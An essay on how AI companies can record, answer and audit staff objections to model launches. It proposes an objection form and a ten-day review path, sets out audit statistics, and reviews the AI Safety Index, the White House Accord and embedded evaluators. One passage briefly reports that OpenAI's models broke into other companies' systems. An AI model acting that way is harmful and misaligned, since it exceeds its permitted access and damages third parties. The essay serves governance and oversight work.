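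The contents list of Anthropic's first Risk Report under this policy, published in February 2026, has no section for staff feedback or a minority view. The report left out the five worrying survey answers about Claude Opus 4.6, which would have fit naturally in such a section. Anthropic came closer in 2025, when it published an internal critique alongside its pilot report on sabotage. Similarly, when the Federal Reserve announces an interest rate decision, it routinely names the members who voted against it and states what they would have preferred.

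OpenAI's nearest equivalent, its review of "AI Safety Concerns", doesn't require anyone to explain why an employee who raised a concern was wrong. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no reporting policies by January 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies have to answer employees who object.

### Objections to a duty to reply

A company's lawyers may worry that written dissents will end up in court or in Congress. In 1975, a House committee subpoenaed a dissent by Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who had criticized American policy on Cyprus. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a text that mixed Boyatt's words with other material. In 2023, another House committee subpoenaed a dissent that embassy staff in Kabul had sent shortly before the city fell to the Taliban, and the State Department eventually let lawmakers read it with the names removed.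 Companies also face lawsuits, and the chairman of OpenAI's safety committee has had to testify in one.

Recording dissents can make people less candid. Chas Freeman, a former ambassador to Saudi Arabia, said that "people won't write the truth if they are afraid it will come out". The Federal Reserve's experience also suggests that people ask fewer questions when they expect outsiders to read a transcript.

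However, employees already write their objections in e-mails and Slack messages, which a court can obtain just as easily. An objection with a reasoned answer should look much better to a judge than an e-mail that nobody answered. To keep discussion candid, the company can record the objection and the answer but not the conversation in between. The NRC lets DPO filers ask for the release of their case with or without their names, and a company could give objectors a similar choice about copies released outside the company. Sending every form through the legal department to keep it secret would be a mistake, because legal privilege protects legal advice, not an engineer's opinion of a test.

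The second worry is time. Suppose six people object to a launch. Each spends two hours writing, each answer takes six hours, and two objectors appeal, each getting a one-hour hearing with three people. That is 12 + 36 + 6 = 54 working hours, which is manageable for a large company. Delaying the launch would cost far more, but answering objections needn't cause a delay if the company starts collecting them early enough. The company also shouldn't spend equal effort on every objection. The NRC now lets managers settle some repeated objections without a panel if the objections contain nothing new, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends more ways to resolve disputes before they escalate.

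The most serious objection is that replies and appeals can become a formality. The State Department's channel shows how this happens. Even the NRC's leaders agreed that they would keep their processes if no decision ever changed as a result, because they value giving staff an official way to speak. That is a decent reason for a government agency, but an AI company that thinks this way may come to treat replying as the only goal.

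Some rules make an empty reply harder to write. The reply should state which of the objector's facts the company accepts and what evidence would reverse its conclusion. Whoever writes it shouldn't be responsible for the launch date. The Department of Energy's dissent process has another good rule, which requires a manager to get a senior official's approval before departing from the review panel's recommendation. An AI company could similarly require a board member's approval when its chief executive wants to launch against the advice of whoever heard the appeal.

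### A one-page form and a ten-day path

The form below contains an invented example. It leaves out the supervisor's section of the NRC's form because the supervisor may be the person who wants to launch the model.

| Part of the form | Example |
|---|---|
| **Objector:** What decision do you object to? | The public launch on the 14th. |
| What did you see? | In the cyberattack trial, 14 of 40 runs crashed. The report counts them as failures by the model, which gives a success rate of 12.5 percent (5 of 40). Without them it is 19 percent (5 of 26). |
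| What do you conclude, and how sure are you? | The model may belong in a higher risk tier. I put the chance at 30 percent. |
| What should the company do? | Repeat the 14 runs before launch. This takes two days. |
| What would change your mind? | Two or fewer successes in the repeated runs. |
| Who may know your name? | Everyone (or only the coordinator). |
| **Named responder:** Which facts do you accept? | All of them. |
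| What is your answer, and why? | We will repeat the runs, because a higher tier would require stronger safeguards. |
| What would reverse your answer? | If the test machines aren't free by Wednesday, we will move the launch. |
| **Objector:** Are you satisfied? | Yes (or I appeal, because...). |
| **Coordinator:** When will we review this? | 90 days after the decision. |

The coordinator should come from outside the release team, and can act as a surrogate for anyone who wants confidentiality. The path takes ten working days:

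| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The company circulates the draft safety report and the form to everyone who tested or reviewed the model. |
| 3 | Forms are due. People can still file later if they have new evidence. |
| 4 | The coordinator groups forms that make the same point and gives each group a named responder. |
| 5 | The panel debates the disputed points. |
| 7 | Written answers are due. |
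| 8 | Objectors accept the answers or appeal. |
| 9 | Someone outside the line of command, such as a member of the oversight committee, hears both sides and writes a recommendation. The executives and the oversight body receive all the forms and answers. |
| 10 | The executives decide, and sign a reason for each objection they reject. |

At Anthropic, this would put the objections in front of the board and the LTBT before the decision instead of after it.

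Missing the day 7 deadline should have a consequence. The State Department took four months to answer Boyatt, twice as long as its rules allowed, and nothing in those rules enforced the limit. An AI company can use the software that checks for missing sign-offs to block the launch until every form has an answer. If the executives have an urgent reason to launch sooner, such as fixing a dangerous fault in the current model, they should have to accept the risk in writing, as NASA's rule requires.

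## Checking whether dissent changes decisions

After a year, a company that keeps a form for every objection will have a file of objections, answers and decisions. An auditor or board member can use it to check whether the objections changed anything, but the obvious statistics are easy to misread.

### What to measure

| Measure | Why it misleads alone | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Objections per release | Few objections may mean that staff agree or that they are afraid. | The share of testers who say in an anonymous survey that they held something back |
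| Share answered before launch | A form letter counts as an answer. | A specialist's opinion of a sample of the answers |
| Share after which the company delayed or restricted the model, or added a safeguard | Staff may raise only easy objections, and the company may have planned the change anyway. | What each objector asked for, and the company's earlier plan |
| What happened to the objectors | People leave or miss promotions for many reasons. | Colleagues in similar jobs who didn't object |
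| Share that later events supported | If the company repairs a fault, nobody sees the harm it would have done. | How likely each objector thought the problem was |

An auditor should calculate separate acceptance rates for corrections, further tests, new safeguards and delays, because a combined rate can mislead. Suppose staff at one company ask for 20 corrections to the wording of safety reports and executives accept 18, while staff at another ask for five launch delays and executives accept one. The first company accepts 90 percent of requests and the second only 20 percent, but only the second has shown that an objection can delay a launch.

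Later events mostly show whether the objections that executives rejected were right. If executives accept the most convincing objections, the rejected ones will be wrong more often than objections in general, and the company may wrongly conclude that its dissenters are alarmists. It helps to ask each objector for a probability when they object. If ten people each gave a 30 percent chance of a different fault and three of those faults occurred, their estimates were accurate, even though seven of the warnings look like false alarms.

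The auditor should follow objectors for at least a year, because a poor review or a missed promotion may come months after the launch. Suppose four of 12 objectors leave within a year, while 15 percent of comparable colleagues do. At that rate, we would expect about two of the 12 to leave, and four or more would leave by chance about 9 percent of the time. That is reason enough to interview the four, but it doesn't prove retaliation, and people who already plan to leave may object more freely. If some objections were confidential, the coordinator can track the outcomes for those objectors and give the auditor only the totals.

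### What would have happened anyway

A delay that follows an objection may have had another cause. Suppose a company launches 20 models. Eight of them draw a serious objection, and the company delays four of those eight. It also delays three of the other 12. That is 50 percent of the models with an objection and 25 percent of those without one, so dissent seems to double the rate of delay. But if objections had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in four.

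Comparing more launches would reduce the role of luck, but models that draw objections probably also have worse test results, which might delay them even if nobody objected. An auditor can compare launches with similar test results, but few companies will have enough of them.

A company can get better evidence by asking its executives to write a provisional decision, including the launch date, restrictions and safeguards, before they read the objections. This takes a few minutes. The executives would then read the objections and the answers, and write their final decision. The differences between the two documents are a reasonable estimate of what the objections changed.

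This estimate can be too low because an executive may have heard an objection informally and already allowed for it. A launch team that expects a tester to object may also fix a fault early, so a very effective process could produce few visible changes. The auditor can ask the team what it fixed for this reason. The estimate can also be too high if executives write a careless first plan so they can appear to improve it.

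### Which cases become public

Outsiders have a harder time checking this, because they learn about dissent mostly through failures, departing employees and lawsuits. The warnings that two OpenAI employees e-mailed to executives became public only after the company's models had broken into other companies' systems. *The New York Times* reported the warnings during Sam Altman's speech at OpenAI's developer conference, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If the warnings had worked, the public would probably never have heard of them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) formally delayed two models, which the public knows because the committee's chair had to testify in court.

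Companies choose which successful objections to announce. Suppose staff raise 100 objections, of which 40 change a decision and 60 don't. Journalists find out about 15 of the failures and one of the successes, and the company announces three more successes. The public sees four successes among 19 cases, or 21 percent. If the company had announced 20 successes instead of three, the public would see 21 among 36, or 58 percent. The true rate is 40 percent either way, so the public record depends mainly on who wanted the cases publicized.

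A company could largely solve this by promising in advance to publish the same few counts for every release. OpenAI could publish them in the annual public report on progress toward its mission, which its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require. In September 2026, shortly before the first report was due, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include when and how the SSC had delayed models or required new safeguards, and how the committee had learned of safety incidents. A complete list would be far more informative than a few examples that OpenAI selects.

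### Twelve objections and no stopped releases

Suppose an auditor finds 12 recorded objections, none of which stopped a release. That is too few to conclude that objecting is useless at this company.

If each objection independently has a probability *p* of stopping a release, the chance that all 12 fail is (1 − *p*)¹². This equals 5 percent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.22. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 22 percent. A rate of 10 percent would also be consistent with the record, since all 12 objections would then fail 28 percent of the time. To bring the upper limit below 5 percent, the auditor would need 59 objections, none of which stopped a release.

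The calculation also assumes the objections are independent, and they often aren't. If the 12 objections concerned three launches, and the executives made a single decision about each, the auditor has only three observations. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63 percent.

This is weak reassurance for executives, because the record is also consistent with a true rate of zero. But some of the 12 objections may have led to a new safeguard without stopping the launch, and some may have been mistaken. The auditor has to read the objections to find out.

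### Following one objection to the decision

With so few cases, an auditor will usually learn more by tracing several objections from the first message to the final decision. The auditor should choose them, partly at random and partly by seriousness, because a company that picks its own examples will pick good ones. For each objection, the auditor can:

1. Find the first message, which may be a Slack post from weeks before anyone filled in a form.
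2. Put the later versions next to it and mark where the meaning changed.
3. Check who received each version, and whether the executives had it before they approved the launch.
4. Compare the launch plan just before they read it with the plan just after.
5. Ask the objector and the executives separately why the plan changed or stayed the same.

Suppose a tester writes on the 2nd that a cyberattack trial was too short to support any conclusion. The team's summary on the 5th calls the trial "limited", and the paper that the executives read on the 9th doesn't mention the objection at all. The auditor can see that the objection disappeared between the 5th and the 9th, which no percentage would have revealed, and can ask whoever edited the paper about it. If the executives had instead read the tester's own words and ordered a longer trial that afternoon, the auditor would have good evidence that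 the objection changed the decision, particularly if nobody had already planned another trial.

The auditor should also work backward from a few delays to see what caused them. If the company has delayed five models and no staff objection contributed to any of the delays, that is worth telling the board. Neither method finds objections that nobody wrote down, so the auditor should also interview some testers chosen at random.

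A board could also let the auditor send a test objection through the company's reporting line. The objection should describe a real fault that the company has already fixed, and only the coordinator and one director should know it is a test. The auditor measures how long the objection takes to reach an executive and how much of its meaning survives. The director should reveal the test before anyone delays a launch over it. A successful test shows that the line delivers messages, though executives may still ignore a real objection.

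### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, using public evidence and a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and its reporting culture and track record. For governance as a whole, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so readers can't tell how much whistleblowing affected a grade.

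The index also covers who can halt a release. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. These findings are useful to a board member, who can ask the company who has the power to halt a release.

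The entry on Meta shows why a company shouldn't be judged by its policy alone. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the institute says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

The experts couldn't trace an objection inside any company, and much of what they knew about internal practice came from the companies' own survey answers. A track record based on public cases also has the selection problem, because a company whose employees are too frightened to complain in public could look better than one whose employees complain openly. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the incidents at OpenAI that summer or its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

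### Anthropic's procedural review

The outside firm that checks Anthropic's procedures about once a year could confirm that the board received both the quarterly updates on reported breaches and staff comments on a Risk Report. The public can't verify either.

But the chief executive could ignore 30 pages of staff comments and still pass the review. If Anthropic adopted a duty to reply, the same firm could check the replies at little extra cost. Even then, a yearly review will come too late to affect most launches.

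### The auditors under the White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

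The companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. An auditor could therefore start on time and report after several more launches.

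The accord calls for audits of controls, not of disagreements among staff. An auditor could find that a monitoring system passes every test and never learn that an employee had warned that it misses one kind of attack. The auditor's access will depend on the contract.

OpenAI's contracts with its four embedded assessors give some idea of what to expect. OpenAI says these assessments fulfill its commitments under the accord, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). One of the assessors, Apollo Research, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if they are contacted by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A nervous tester therefore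 can't use Apollo as a confidential channel. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where an auditor would expect many objections to first appear.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is fair for a pilot, but the procedure doesn't help an employee who wants to stay anonymous, because the assessor has to ask for them.

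Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumors out of the report, but it lets OpenAI block a true account that exists only in people's memories. Apollo may at least tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Another assessor, the nonprofit Transluce, has better access to the board. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will give its complete findings to the SSC and can raise concerns with it directly. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't learn what it found in an unreleased model while OpenAI is still deciding whether to launch it.

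Anthropic has gone further by giving a METR team employee-like access, which it announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the assessment, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected its evidence. A count of objections and delays would reveal much less about how to build a model, so a company would have a weaker excuse for redacting it.

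It also matters who receives the auditor's findings. Not For Private Gain reports that every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except the chair of the Safety and Security Committee also sits on the board of the company the nonprofit oversees. Two recently appointed directors run businesses that are OpenAI customers. A formally independent board committee may still include people who would rather not delay a launch.

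Companies that haven't yet signed with an auditor can still include a review of dissent in the contract. The contract should give the auditor the full file of objections and let any employee contact the auditor without the company finding out. The auditor could then trace five or six objections a year and report the results directly to the board committee, including any the executives would prefer to leave out.
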